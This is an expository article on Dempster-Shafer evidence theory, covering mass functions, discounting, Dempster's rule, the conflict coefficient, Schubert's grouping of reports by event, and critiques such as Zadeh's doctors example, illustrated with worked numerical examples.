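# Combining conflicting reports with Dempster-Shafer theory when they may concern different events

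## Reports, reliability and the question of which event they describe

Dempster-Shafer theory, also called evidence theory or the theory of belief functions, is a mathematical framework for stating how strongly evidence supports a proposition and for combining evidence from several sources. It extends probability theory by letting a source support a set of answers without dividing that support among them. *Introduction to the theory of belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) lists applications in medicine, defence, finance and climate change. Reports are hardest to combine when they contradict each other, the reliability of each source is unknown, and they may describe different events.

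*On Nonspecific Evidence* (Schubert, 1993) gives a small example with all of these difficulties. Burglars have robbed two bakers' shops, at One and Two Baker Street. One witness says that the burglar at One Baker Street was probably brown-haired. A second, anonymous witness says that the burglar "at Baker Street" might have been red-haired. Schubert gives the first statement a strength of 0.8 and the second 0.4. The second statement does not specify which shop. If the anonymous witness means the burglar at number One, at least one of the witnesses is wrong. If the anonymous witness means the burglar at number Two, both may be right.

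### Frame, mass, belief and plausibility

The theory starts from a question and a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is true. This list is the *frame*, written Θ. For the burglar's hair, it could be Θ = {brown, red, other}. Evidence can only bear on distinctions that the frame contains. Shafer (2016), in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, gives the example of Sherlock Holmes with evidence of an inside job, which he can represent only if his frame distinguishes insiders from outsiders.

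A *report* is one piece of evidence from one source, and a *mass function* expresses it. The mass function m gives each set of answers A a weight m(A) between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1. Pichon reads m(A) as the probability of knowing only that the answer lies in A. The word "only" is important here. Mass on {brown, red} supports "brown or red" and favours neither colour. The two Baker Street reports become

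m₁({brown}) = 0.8, m₁(Θ) = 0.2

m₂({red}) = 0.4, m₂(Θ) = 0.6.

Since Θ contains every answer, the mass on it favours none of them. It expresses ignorance.

The *belief* in a proposition A is the total mass that implies A, which is the sum of m(B) over all non-empty subsets B of A. The *plausibility* of A is the total mass compatible with A, which is the sum of m(B) over all sets B that share at least one answer with A. Plausibility is therefore 1 minus the belief in not-A.

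| Proposition | Belief, first report | Plausibility, first report | Belief, second report | Plausibility, second report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brown | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| red | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| other | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| not brown | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

The first report gives red hair no support, but red still has a plausibility of 0.2 because 0.2 of the mass is on the whole frame, which includes red. Both reports put weight s on one proposition and 1 − s on the whole frame. This is the simplest form that a report with any content can take, and Shafer named it a *simple support function*.

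Mass on Θ behaves differently from probability spread evenly over the answers. Suppose an investigator divides the 0.6 that the second report assigns to Θ equally among the three answers. Red rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and brown receives 0.2 although the witness never mentioned it. The result also depends on how finely the investigator lists the colours. If "other" is split into "black" and "fair", each of the four colours receives 0.15 and red drops to 0.55, although the report hasn't changed. Under the mass function, the belief in red is 0.4 with either list.

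Smets (2000), in *Belief Functions and the Transferable Belief Model*, works through the same contrast for a murder. A witness of reliability 0.7 testifies that the killer is male, and the investigator had no prior leaning either way. A standard probability calculation gives 1 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85 for "male". The belief function gives 0.7 for "male" and 0 for "female". Smets would count the extra 0.15 only if the murderer had been picked at random from a half-male population. A Bayesian can reply that someone who really holds even prior odds loses information by leaving them out. Both positions are reasonable, since 0.7 measures how far the testimony supports "male" and 0.85 measures how likely "male" is once prior opinion is included. Keeping prior opinion out of each report helps when there are many to combine, because otherwise the same opinion is counted again with every witness.

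Smets also argues that complete ignorance must mean mass 1 on the whole frame. Three sheets of paper, A, B and C, each bear an unknown proposition, and exactly one is true. By symmetry, each deserves the same belief α. Smets then adds that there is no reason to believe "A or B" any more or less than C, so "A or B" also gets α. But the belief in "A or B" is at least the belief in A plus the belief in B, so α ≥ 2α, and α must be 0. This result depends on the added requirement, which a probabilist will reject because "A or B" covers two of three equally placed sheets and deserves twice the probability of C. The argument probably persuades only readers who already think of belief as support from evidence.

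### How a witness's reliability becomes a mass

Shafer's *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* explains how a number such as 0.8 can come from a witness's reliability. Betty tells Shafer that a tree fell on his car, and he has found witnesses like Betty reliable 90% of the time. If she is reliable, a tree fell on the car, so 0.9 becomes mass on "a tree fell". If she is unreliable, her statement leaves both possibilities open, because a careless witness can be right by accident. The remaining 0.1 therefore goes to the whole frame and not to "no tree fell", for which Betty has provided no evidence. In general, a witness who is reliable with probability s supports what he says to degree s, and the remaining 1 − s goes to the whole frame.

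The 0.9 is a frequency among witnesses and doesn't depend on how often trees fall on cars. Shafer places Betty in a class of people whose past statements, on quite different subjects, had a similar claim to trust. This makes the method widely usable, but the result depends heavily on the choice of class. There is hardly any class to choose for an anonymous witness, so the 0.4 at Baker Street can only be somebody's judgement.

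The same reasoning works when a witness can only narrow the answer down. In an example from Denœux's *Theory of belief functions*, the suspects in a murder are Peter, John and Mary. A witness who is drunk 20% of the time saw the murderer leave in the dark and can only say that it was a man. So {Peter, John} receives a mass of 0.8, which is not divided between the two men, and the whole frame receives 0.2.

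"Unreliable" here means uninformative. A report known to be a lie is informative, because it implies that the opposite is true. If the first Baker Street witness told the truth with probability 0.8 and deliberately lied with probability 0.2, the 0.2 would belong on "not brown" instead of on Θ. *Relevance and truthfulness in information correction and fusion* develops a scheme that covers both irrelevant sources and sources that lie. The methods for sorting reports by event mostly assume that a bad source is merely uninformative.

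An investigator may also come to trust a source less after receiving its report. *Discounting* handles this by moving part of the report's mass to the whole frame. If α is the degree to which the investigator believes the source to be reliable, the discounted mass function m′ is

m′(A) = α · m(A) for every set A other than Θ

m′(Θ) = 1 − α + α · m(Θ).

Suppose the investigator finds that the street lamp outside One Baker Street was out and now trusts the first witness only to degree α = 0.5. The mass on brown falls to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the mass on Θ rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. On this report alone, the plausibility of red rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The report is unchanged when α = 1, and all its mass lies on Θ when α = 0. For simple support functions, the idea of discounting is much older than Dempster-Shafer theory. Shafer notes that George Hooper, an English bishop, gave a rule for secondhand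 testimony in 1699: if B is reliable with probability p₂ and says that A, reliable with probability p₁, reported an event, the event deserves belief p₁p₂, which is also the result of discounting A's report by p₂.

The formula uses one α for everything the source might say, but a witness may be good at recognising red hair and poor at telling brown from black. *Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and contextual discounting* (2023), a paper on medical images, allows for such differences by using a separate reliability for each possible true answer.

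Choosing α is the harder problem. *Threat assessment of a possible Vehicle-Born Improvised Explosive Device using DSmT* (2010) uses approximate values chosen to reflect good confidence in two sources and low confidence in a third. *Evidence combination for a large number of sources* (2017) describes a way to estimate reliability from the reports themselves, in which a source is rated less reliable the more it conflicts with the others. This is reasonable as long as all the sources are describing the same event, but in the Baker Street case it could lower a witness's reliability because they saw a different burglar.

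### The action part and the event part

The frame {brown, red, other} lists the possible hair colours of a single burglar, but two burglaries may have been committed by different people. "Brown" and "red" contradict each other only if both reports describe the same person.

Schubert (1996), in *Specifying Nonspecific Evidence*, therefore divides each report into an *action part*, which is what the report says happened, and an *event part*, which is the event or events it may concern. The first witness's report has the action part "brown-haired" and the event part "number One". The anonymous witness's report has the action part "red-haired" and the event part "number One or number Two", which makes it *nonspecific* in Schubert's terms. The masses of 0.8 and 0.4 belong to the action parts.

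Sometimes the event parts of two reports show whether the reports can concern the same event. A report about number One and a report about number Two cannot concern the same burglary, regardless of how the witnesses describe the burglar's hair. Often the event parts leave the question open. If one report concerns event 1 or 2 and another concerns event 2 or 3, both may concern event 2, or they may concern different events.

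Combining reports about different events as if they concerned the same one causes errors whether the reports disagree or agree. If they disagree, each wrongly weakens the other. A report of a red-haired man at number Two, for example, lowers the belief that the man at number One had brown hair, although it is irrelevant to him. Reports that agree wrongly strengthen each other. Suppose one witness supports "brown" to degree 0.8 for the burglar at number One, and another supports "brown" to degree 0.5 for a different burglar at number Two. An investigator who assumes the burglars are the same man will reason that at least one of the two witnesses is reliable with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and will believe "brown" to that degree. The evidence supports "brown" only to degree 0.8 for the first burglar and 0.5 for the second, but there is no conflict between the reports to alert the investigator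 to the mistake.

A larger frame could avoid the problem. With three possible colours at each shop, there are nine pairs of answers. The first report supports the three pairs with brown at number One, and the anonymous report supports the five pairs with red at one shop or the other. The only pair they share is brown at number One and red at number Two, so the contradiction disappears without anyone deciding which burglar the second witness saw. This is arguably the cleaner treatment when there are only two shops. But ten burglaries would need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and nobody can write down the frame without knowing how many burglaries there were. Schubert instead sorts the reports into groups, one for each event, and then reasons about each event separately.

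### Where the problem came from

The theory began in statistics. In the late 1960s the Harvard statistician Arthur Dempster published a series of articles on "upper and lower probabilities", in which he tried to draw conclusions about an unknown quantity from data without first assigning it a prior probability. Shafer took Dempster's course in 1971 and became more interested in the work's calculus of belief than in its statistical purpose. He reasoned that the calculus could also be used for ordinary evidence, such as testimony. His book *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976) set the theory out in those terms, including discounting and *Dempster's rule*, the operation that combines independent reports. Artificial intelligence researchers took up the theory in 1981, when Jeff Barnett of Northrop gave it its present name. John Lowrance and Tom Garvey of the research institute SRI also adopted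 it early. According to Schubert, they were the first to suggest using the conflict between pieces of evidence as a measure of the distance between them.

The grouping problem arose from a military emergency in 1980, when the Swedish navy spent several weeks hunting what it later judged to be two foreign submarines near the country's largest naval base. According to Bergsten, Schubert and Svensson (1997), in *Applying Data Mining and Machine Learning Techniques to Submarine Intelligence Analysis*, intelligence reports peaked at about 1,000 a year between 1986 and 1988, and their group at the defence research establishment began secret work on analysing them in 1986. About 80% of the reports were human observations, and civilians had made 80% of those. A government commission that reviewed more than 6,000 reports in 1995 accepted that some of the observations were credible but declined to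 say how many.

A typical report gave a time and a place, a probability that it was true, and perhaps a speed, a direction or a type of submarine, but it never identified which submarine. The action part was explicit, while the analysts had to work out the event part from circumstances. Two sightings an hour and 60 kilometres apart cannot concern the same submarine if its top speed is 30 kilometres an hour. A single submarine is also less likely if sensors between the two positions detected nothing. The work fed into Dezzy, a decision support system meant to help analysts locate and track submarines.

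For pairs of reports that such considerations did not settle, Schubert used the conflict between the reports as the probability that they referred to different submarines. The reason given is that different events are likely to differ in what happens, so reports about them tend to be less compatible than reports about the same event. This is plausible, but many of the Swedish reports were of doubtful quality, and a mistaken sighting can contradict a correct one as much as a sighting of a second submarine can.

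## Dempster's rule and the conflict coefficient

The conflict that Schubert used to separate submarines comes out of Dempster's rule, which combines reports by multiplying their masses. Suppose one report puts mass m₁(B) on a set of answers B, and another puts mass m₂(C) on a set C. If the true answer lies in both sets, it lies in their intersection B ∩ C, so the product m₁(B) · m₂(C) goes to that intersection. Some pairs of sets have no answer in common. The products of those pairs add up to the *conflict coefficient*:

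k = Σ m₁(B) · m₂(C), over all pairs with B ∩ C = ∅.

One answer in the frame is true, so no mass can stay on the empty set. The rule discards k and divides the remaining products by 1 − k, which makes them sum to 1 again. This step is the *normalisation*. The combined mass of a non-empty set A is therefore

(m₁ ⊕ m₂)(A) = 1/(1 − k) · Σ m₁(B) · m₂(C), over all pairs with B ∩ C = A.

Suppose for now that both Baker Street witnesses describe the burglar at number One. Their reports combine as follows.

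| First witness | Anonymous witness | Answers in common | Product | Divided by 0.68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brown, 0.8 | red, 0.4 | none | 0.32 | discarded |
| brown, 0.8 | Θ, 0.6 | brown | 0.48 | 0.706 |
| Θ, 0.2 | red, 0.4 | red | 0.08 | 0.118 |
| Θ, 0.2 | Θ, 0.6 | all (undecided) | 0.12 | 0.176 |

So k = 0.32. The belief in brown falls from 0.8 to 0.706, while the belief in red falls further, from 0.4 to 0.118. In general, when two contradictory reports have strengths a and b, the belief in what the first one supports is a(1 − b)/(1 − ab) (Wilson, 2013, *Rules, Belief Functions and Default Logic*).

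Combining reports that name larger sets can also narrow down the answer. Lecture slides from NC State University (2022) combine a report with mass 0.7 on {θ₁} and 0.3 on {θ₁, θ₂} with another that has 0.6 on {θ₂, θ₃, θ₄} and 0.4 on the whole frame. The conflict is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The answer θ₂ gets a mass of 0.18/0.58 = 0.310, although neither report singled it out.

For n reports, the rule takes one set from each report, multiplies their masses and assigns the product to the intersection of the sets. The coefficient k is again the total that falls on empty intersections. Combining the reports one at a time, in any order, gives the same result. In *Probability judgement*, Shafer (2016) applied the rule to five clues about which part of his Kansas house came first, with strengths from 0.08 for a neighbour's opinion to 0.98 for a concrete footing. Five simple support functions produce 2⁵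 = 32 products. None of the clues contradicted the others, so k was 0, and the belief that the concrete part came first was 0.98. Shafer's Bayesian analysis of the same clues also gave 0.98.

The rule is undefined when k = 1, because no mass is left to normalise. When k is close to 1, normalisation magnifies the very small mass that remains, which is the source of Zadeh's counterexample.

### The derivation from hidden reliabilities

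Multiplying masses makes sense if each mass is the probability that a witness is reliable or unreliable. The investigator doesn't know which witnesses are reliable, but can list the possibilities:

- Both are reliable, with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The hair would have to be both brown and red, which is impossible.
- Only the first witness is reliable, with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The hair is brown.
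- Only the anonymous witness is reliable, with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The hair is red.
- Neither is reliable, with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The hair could be any colour.

The investigator removes the impossible combination and divides the other three probabilities by their total, 0.68, which again gives 0.706, 0.118 and 0.176. This is ordinary conditioning on the fact that the witnesses are not both reliable.

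The conflict coefficient k is therefore the prior probability of the combinations that the investigator rules out. It is not the probability that a witness is unreliable, because if both witnesses describe the same burglar, at least one is certainly unreliable, whether k is 0.32 or 0.01. A high k does not suggest poor witnesses either. In one of Shafer's examples, Betty says that a limb fell on his car and Sally says that none did. Each is reliable with probability 0.9, so k is 0.81. The remaining combinations have probabilities of 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, so each statement receives a belief of 9/19, and the other 1/19 supports neither.

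Shafer uses a story about coded messages to extend the derivation to every mass function. Somebody draws a code at random and uses it to send a true message. The receiver knows the possible codes and their probabilities, but not which one the sender drew, so he decodes the message with each. The mass on a set B is the total probability of the codes that decode the message as "the answer is in B". With two messages and two independently drawn codes, some pairs of codes produce contradictory readings. *Belief in Belief Functions* (2013) explains that normalisation is conditioning on the pairs whose readings are consistent.

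Wilson (2013), in *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule*, objects to assuming independence and then conditioning on consistency. An investigator who knows that two witnesses contradict each other also knows that their reliabilities are dependent, and so should not start by treating them as independent. The coded messages avoid this difficulty because the sender draws the codes before anyone can compare the readings. Shafer accepts that independence holds only beforehand, writing that it "disappears when conflict is discerned" (quoted in *Intensional Cyberforensics*, 2013). But Wilson points out that it is often hard to tell whether real evidence resembles a randomly coded message.

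For simple support functions, Wilson has a derivation that does not start from independence. An unreliable witness provides no information. Learning that the anonymous witness is unreliable should therefore leave the first witness's reliability at 0.8, and learning that the first is unreliable should leave the anonymous witness's at 0.4. Let x be the probability that only the first witness is reliable, y the probability that only the anonymous witness is, and z the probability that neither is. Then

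x/(x + z) = 0.8, so x = 4z

y/(y + z) = 0.4, so y = 2z/3.

Since x + y + z = 1, z is 0.176, x is 0.706 and y is 0.118, as before. The two conditions are still a form of independence, but the contradiction between the witnesses does not undermine them.

Wilson also proves that, for mass functions in general, Dempster's rule is the only rule that gives impossible combinations a probability of zero and satisfies two assumptions. The first is that removing a possible reading of a report has the same effect before combination as after it. The second is that, if evidence is certain and contradicts none of a report's readings, it leaves the report's masses unchanged. Wilson calls the first assumption "rather a strong one" and does not know when it should hold.

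### What the rule assumes

The derivation has four premises: the witnesses' reliabilities are independent, their reports concern the same event, the frame contains the true answer, and comparing the reports reveals only which combinations are impossible.

Without independence, reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 do not determine k. Suppose both witnesses relied on the same street lamp, and any light good enough for the anonymous witness was good enough for the first. Then both are reliable with probability 0.4, only the first is with probability 0.4, and neither is with probability 0.2. Conditioning on the witnesses not both being reliable gives brown 0.667 and red 0. If instead at least one of them is always reliable, both are reliable with probability 0.2, and the result is brown 0.75 and red 0.25. k can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, and it is 0.32 only under independence.

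Dempster's rule can also overstate the support from agreeing reports when they are dependent. In Shafer's example, Betty and Sally both report hearing a burglar, but both may have heard a dog. Suppose a dog made the noise with probability 0.2, and each woman is otherwise reliable with probability 0.9. Each report alone has strength 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and Dempster's rule would combine them to give 1 − 0.28² = 0.92. The correct belief in a burglar is 0.8 × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.79, because a dog would mislead both women. To correct the error, Shafer includes the dog in the frame and treats the evidence about it as a separate item.

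Critics complained that Shafer offered only intuition for deciding when evidence is independent, while probability theory has a definition. Shafer replied that a Bayesian also has to judge whether the definition applies to the evidence at hand. The reply is fair, but it leaves the investigator without a test for independence. According to *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources*, Dempster stressed how vague independence is outside statistics.

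Dempster's rule excludes the possibility that both witnesses are reliable, which is justified only if their conflicting reports concern the same event. If the anonymous witness saw the burglar at number Two, both witnesses can be right, and the beliefs should stay at 0.8 for brown hair at number One and 0.4 for red hair at number Two. Combining the reports anyway lowers these beliefs to 0.706 and 0.118. The mistake cannot be detected from k, which is 0.32 whether or not the witnesses saw the same man.

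An incomplete frame can create conflict between compatible reports. Suppose one witness says a burglar's hair was "not brown" with strength 0.8, and another says it was "not red" with strength 0.4. If the frame is {brown, red}, the statements mean "red" and "brown", and the conflict k is 0.32. If the frame also contains "other", both statements can be true, since the burglar may be fair-haired. Then k is 0, and the mass of 0.32 supports "other". Smets drops the normalisation when the frame may be incomplete. Wilson prefers to complete the frame by adding an answer that means "none of these".

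The premise about comparing the reports is the easiest to overlook. Shafer (2010), in *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief*, states that once the investigator has adjusted the probabilities for the impossible combinations, nothing else in the reports would help a gambler beat them. He concedes that it is easy to construct cases where this is clearly wrong.

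The three prisoners puzzle is one such case. One of Art, Bob and Carl will be executed, each with probability 1/3. Art persuades a guard to name one of the others who will go free, and the guard names Carl. Combining the guard's answer with the original probabilities raises Art's probability of execution to 1/2. But the guard would never have named Art. If the guard chooses at random between Bob and Carl when Art is to be executed, Art's probability is still 1/3.

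Agreement between witnesses can also carry information that the rule leaves out. Suppose ten hair colours are equally likely, two witnesses are each reliable with probability 0.5, and an unreliable witness names a colour at random. Both say "brown". No combination is impossible, so Dempster's rule gives brown 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. But a witness says "brown" with probability 0.55 if the hair is brown and 0.05 if it is not, and Bayes' theorem gives

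0.1 × 0.55² / (0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05²) = 0.93.

The result is higher because two unreliable witnesses would seldom name the same colour, so their agreement is evidence that they are reliable. This calculation requires a prior for the colours and a model of how unreliable witnesses guess. Dempster's rule requires neither, but it cannot use the agreement as evidence of reliability.

### The weight of conflict

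Shafer measured evidence on a logarithmic scale, on which a simple support function of strength s has a *weight of evidence* of −log(1 − s). Combining two reports that support the same proposition multiplies their uncommitted masses, so their weights add. Reports of strengths 0.8 and 0.5 for "brown" leave 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 uncommitted. The examples here use natural logarithms, so the two weights are 1.609 and 0.693, and the combined weight is 2.303.

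The *weight of conflict* is −log(1 − k), where k is the conflict coefficient. It is 0 when the reports do not conflict and grows without limit as k approaches 1. Bengtsson and Schubert note in *Dempster-Shafer clustering using Potts spin mean field theory* that it equals −log(1 − s₁s₂) for two contradictory simple support functions of strengths s₁ and s₂.

The weight of conflict adds up over successive combinations for the same reason. Let k₁ be the conflict between two reports and k₂ the conflict between their combined, normalised result and a third. A share 1 − k₁ of the total product survives the first combination, and a share 1 − k₂ of that survives the next. The overall conflict k therefore satisfies

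1 − k = (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)

−log(1 − k) = −log(1 − k₁) − log(1 − k₂).

Suppose a third Baker Street witness supports "red" with strength 0.5. The first two reports combined give brown 0.706, so k₂ = 0.706 × 0.5 = 0.353. The weights of the two steps are −log 0.68 = 0.386 and −log 0.647 = 0.435, which sum to 0.821. Adding the probabilities of the consistent combinations gives the same result. Either the first witness is unreliable, with probability 0.2, or only the first is reliable, with probability 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24. So 1 − k = 0.44, and −log 0.44 = 0.821. The coefficients themselves do not add, since 0.32 and 0.353 sum to 0.673 while k is 0.56.

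Shafer used logarithms for evidence because of this additivity, which makes the weight of conflict equally convenient for adding up contradictions. The weight of conflict in a set of reports can still differ from the sum over its pairs. Here the first witness has a weight of conflict of 0.386 with the anonymous witness and 0.511 with the third, while the two who support "red" do not conflict. The pairs sum to 0.897, but the weight of conflict for all three reports together is 0.821. Bengtsson and Schubert use sums over pairs as an approximation because they are much easier to compute.

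*A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2013) shows that additive weights and Dempster's rule determine each other, so anyone who rejects the rule loses additivity as a reason for using the logarithmic scale.

### The objection from frequencies

If masses are probabilities, it seems that they should agree with frequencies we can count. Lemmer (2013), in *Confidence Factors, Empiricism and the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, shows that combined masses can disagree with them. In the example, an urn contains light red balls (a), heavy red balls (b) and heavy blue balls (c). One sensor detects weight and another detects colour, both without error. Lemmer sets each sensor's masses equal to the fractions of balls that receive each reading.

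Suppose there are equally many balls of each kind. The weight sensor's masses are 1/3 on {a} and 2/3 on {b, c}, and the colour sensor's are 2/3 on {a, b} and 1/3 on {c}. "Light" and "blue" contradict each other, so k = 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Normalisation gives

m({a}) = (1/3 × 2/3)/(8/9) = 1/4

m({b}) = (2/3 × 2/3)/(8/9) = 1/2

m({c}) = (2/3 × 1/3)/(8/9) = 1/4.

The true fractions are 1/3 each. The rule also gives a conflict of 1/9 between two sensors that never contradict each other. Lemmer attributes the error to the assumption that the sensors are independent. Accurate sensors both respond to the true kind of the ball, so their readings are related, and fully independent readings would sometimes contradict each other. *Dempster-Shafer Belief Function* (2017) likewise concludes that experts cannot be unconditionally independent under a frequency interpretation.

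Lemmer also describes a procedure for which the rule is correct. The sensors label the balls at random and independently, somebody throws away every ball with contradictory labels, and each remaining ball then receives a true kind that fits its labels. The fraction thrown away is k. But this reverses the usual order, in which the facts exist before anyone observes them.

Other work reaches a similar conclusion from probability theory. Brodzik and Enders (2007), in *A case of combination of evidence in the Dempster-Shafer theory*, present a case with non-zero conflict in which the combined masses differ from the probabilities given by the law of total probability. *On the mathematical theory of evidence and Dempster's rule of combination* argues that combining the original masses directly is inconsistent with the probability calculus. Its alternative amounts to a weighted average, in which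 conflict disappears. With equal weights, the Baker Street reports would average to brown 0.4, red 0.2 and undecided 0.4. But averaging also removes the benefit of corroboration. Two independent witnesses who agree, each with strength 0.9, would support their statement only to degree 0.9, instead of the 0.99 given by Dempster's rule.

Shafer replies that the frequencies behind a mass function describe witnesses, not the cases they report on. Betty's 0.9 is such a frequency, and her statement connects it to a fallen tree only on this occasion, so a count of damaged cars cannot refute the 0.9.

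The urn is different because Lemmer's masses are the frequencies of the answers. Shafer calls this a permanent relation between the evidence and the question, and says Dempster's rule is not appropriate when more than one report has such a relation. The rule does work for the urn if the masses describe the readings for a single ball. When the sensors read "heavy" and "red", one report puts mass 1 on {b, c} and the other puts mass 1 on {a, b}, so the rule correctly puts mass 1 on b.

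The same distinction answers an objection in *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015), which rejects the rule because it combines two reports that agree on a coin's bias into a more extreme bias. If both sources say that heads has probability 0.7, the rule raises it to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845 and gives a conflict of 0.42, even though the reports are identical. But these reports don't meet Shafer's conditions, because both state the coin's own probabilities.

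*A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* (2014) recalls a result by Halpern and Fagin that Dempster's rule agrees with Bayes' theorem when one mass function is a prior and the other encodes how likely an observation is under each answer. Suppose "brown" has a prior probability of 0.3, and a witness's statement is four times as likely if the hair is brown as if it is not. The second mass function then assigns 0.8 to "brown" and 0.2 to "not brown". Dempster's rule gives brown 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63, the same as Bayes' theorem.

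Shafer's reply therefore defends the rule only when the masses are based on how often a source has been reliable. A lookout whose past sightings have proved reliable 80% of the time meets his conditions if the other premises hold. The reply does not cover two sonar stations whose masses are based on how often each type of submarine passes, and the conflict between them can be as spurious as the 1/9 in Lemmer's urn.

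## Zadeh's example and the proposed repairs

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory. He presented it in a 1979 Berkeley memorandum and again in his 1984 review of Shafer's book. In his example, two doctors examine a patient who has exactly one of three conditions: meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. The first doctor gives meningitis a mass of 0.99 and the tumour 0.01. The second gives concussion 0.99 and the tumour 0.01.

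| First doctor | Second doctor | Answers in common | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| meningitis, 0.99 | concussion, 0.99 | none | 0.9801 |
| meningitis, 0.99 | tumour, 0.01 | none | 0.0099 |
| tumour, 0.01 | concussion, 0.99 | none | 0.0099 |
| tumour, 0.01 | tumour, 0.01 | tumour | 0.0001 |

The first three products sum to k = 0.9999. Normalisation divides the remaining 0.0001 by 1 − k, which is also 0.0001. The tumour therefore receives a mass of 1, meaning certainty, even though both doctors considered it very unlikely.

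Zadeh objected to the normalisation, not to the multiplication of masses. He argued that normalising suppresses an important part of what the experts think, and illustrated this with the example of a minister of defence who polls ten experts about the position of a submarine. Three are certain that it is in a particular area, and four believe that there is no submarine. If the minister ignores those four, the share who are certain rises from 3/10 to 3/6, and a reader who sees only the new figure cannot tell that he left anyone out.

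Dezert and Smarandache show in *DSmT* that the tumour still receives a mass of 1 when the doctors' two masses of 0.01 are replaced with any positive numbers ε₁ and ε₂. They call this result absurd, or at least counterintuitive.

### Zadeh and Ralescu's condition

Zadeh also proposed a restriction on which reports may be combined. *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Zadeh, 1986) treats a mass function as a summary of a database. *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013, first presented in 1986) uses this picture to state the restriction. The database is a table with one row for each person and one column for each source. Each cell contains the set of answers that the source leaves open for that person, and the mass on a set is the fraction of cells in the column that contain that set. Two reports are combinable only if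 some table matches the masses in both reports without a contradiction in any row.

Zadeh's doctors fail this test. The first column contains "meningitis" in 99% of the rows, and the second column contains only "concussion" and "tumour", so those rows are contradictory.

The condition is very strict, however, and the Baker Street reports fail it too. In a table of ten rows, "brown" would appear eight times in the first column and "red" four times in the second, so at least two rows would contain both. In general, two contradictory simple support functions pass only if their strengths sum to 1 or less, so two good witnesses who contradict each other could never be combined. Meeting the condition also does not guarantee a correct result. Lemmer's urn passes, because the balls provide a table without contradictions, yet Dempster's rule gave the wrong fractions there.

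Yen (2013), in *Can Evidence Be Combined in the Dempster-Shafer Theory*, replies that the condition assumes that both mass functions describe the same whole population. It then requires a single probability distribution consistent with the beliefs and plausibilities of both reports. Yen instead takes each mass function to describe the cases that share a particular piece of evidence. One might describe the ages of employees in the accounting department, and another the ages of employees in California. Their combination describes the ages of accounting employees in California, which need not resemble those of either larger group. On this reading, reports can be combined whenever k is less than 1, although Dempster's rule still needs further assumptions, such as conditional independence.

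Yen's reading makes the result in the doctors example less strange. Among patients with the first doctor's findings, 99% have meningitis, 1% have a tumour and none has concussion. None of the patients with the second doctor's findings has meningitis. A patient with both sets of findings must therefore have a tumour, however rare such patients are.

### What the doctors' masses assert

The usual defence of Dempster's rule starts from those two zeros. Neither doctor puts any mass on the whole frame, so the first doctor's report gives concussion a plausibility of 0 and the second's gives meningitis a plausibility of 0. In terms of the hidden reliabilities behind Dempster's rule, each doctor is certainly reliable. If both are, the patient has neither concussion nor meningitis, which leaves tumour as the only diagnosis.

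*Peeling algorithm on Zadeh's Example*, a guide to a software package for belief functions, credits Rolf Haenni with re-examining Zadeh's criticism in a 2005 paper. *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2007) cites the argument that trouble with Dempster's rule often comes from an incorrect or incomplete model of the problem. Bayes' theorem gives the same result as Dempster's rule for the doctors if the three diagnoses start out equally likely and the doctors' evidence is independent given the true diagnosis. The doctors' probabilities then multiply to 0.99 × 0, 0 × 0.99 and 0.01 × 0.01, so only the tumour has a product above zero.

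Real doctors make mistakes. Suppose the investigator considers each of them reliable to degree 0.9 and discounts both reports accordingly. The first report becomes meningitis 0.891, tumour 0.009 and whole frame 0.1, and the second becomes concussion 0.891, tumour 0.009 and whole frame 0.1. Before normalisation, their combination gives

meningitis: 0.891 × 0.1 = 0.0891

concussion: 0.1 × 0.891 = 0.0891

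tumour: 0.009 × 0.009 + 2 × 0.009 × 0.1 = 0.0019

undecided: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

These sum to 0.190, so k is 0.810. Dividing by 0.190 gives meningitis and concussion 0.469 each and the tumour 0.010, with 0.053 undecided. The table shows how the result depends on the reliability.

| Reliability of each doctor | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Undecided | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 | 0.8099 |
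| 0.99 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.9800 |
| 0.999 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.057 | 0.000 | 0.9979 |
| 0.9999 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.340 | 0.000 | 0.9997 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9999 |

The tumour becomes the leading diagnosis only when each doctor is wrong at most about once in 10,000 cases. At that error rate, a mistake by either doctor is about as unlikely as their agreement on a tumour. The complaint that the doctors' numbers don't matter also no longer applies after discounting. With a reliability of 0.9, the tumour receives 0.010 if each doctor gave it 0.01, but 0.745 if each gave it 0.5.

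Critics do not accept discounting as a general answer. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects to using it as an ad hoc fix after a bad result, and asks what an investigator should do without any information about reliability, or when both sources are equally reliable. Equally reliable sources can still be discounted, as they are throughout the table. Missing information is a more serious problem, but meningitis and concussion stay far ahead of the tumour at every reliability up to 0.999. The objection to timing is fair, because an investigator should discount before seeing the result. Putting no mass on the whole frame is already a judgement about reliability, since it treats the report as perfectly reliable.

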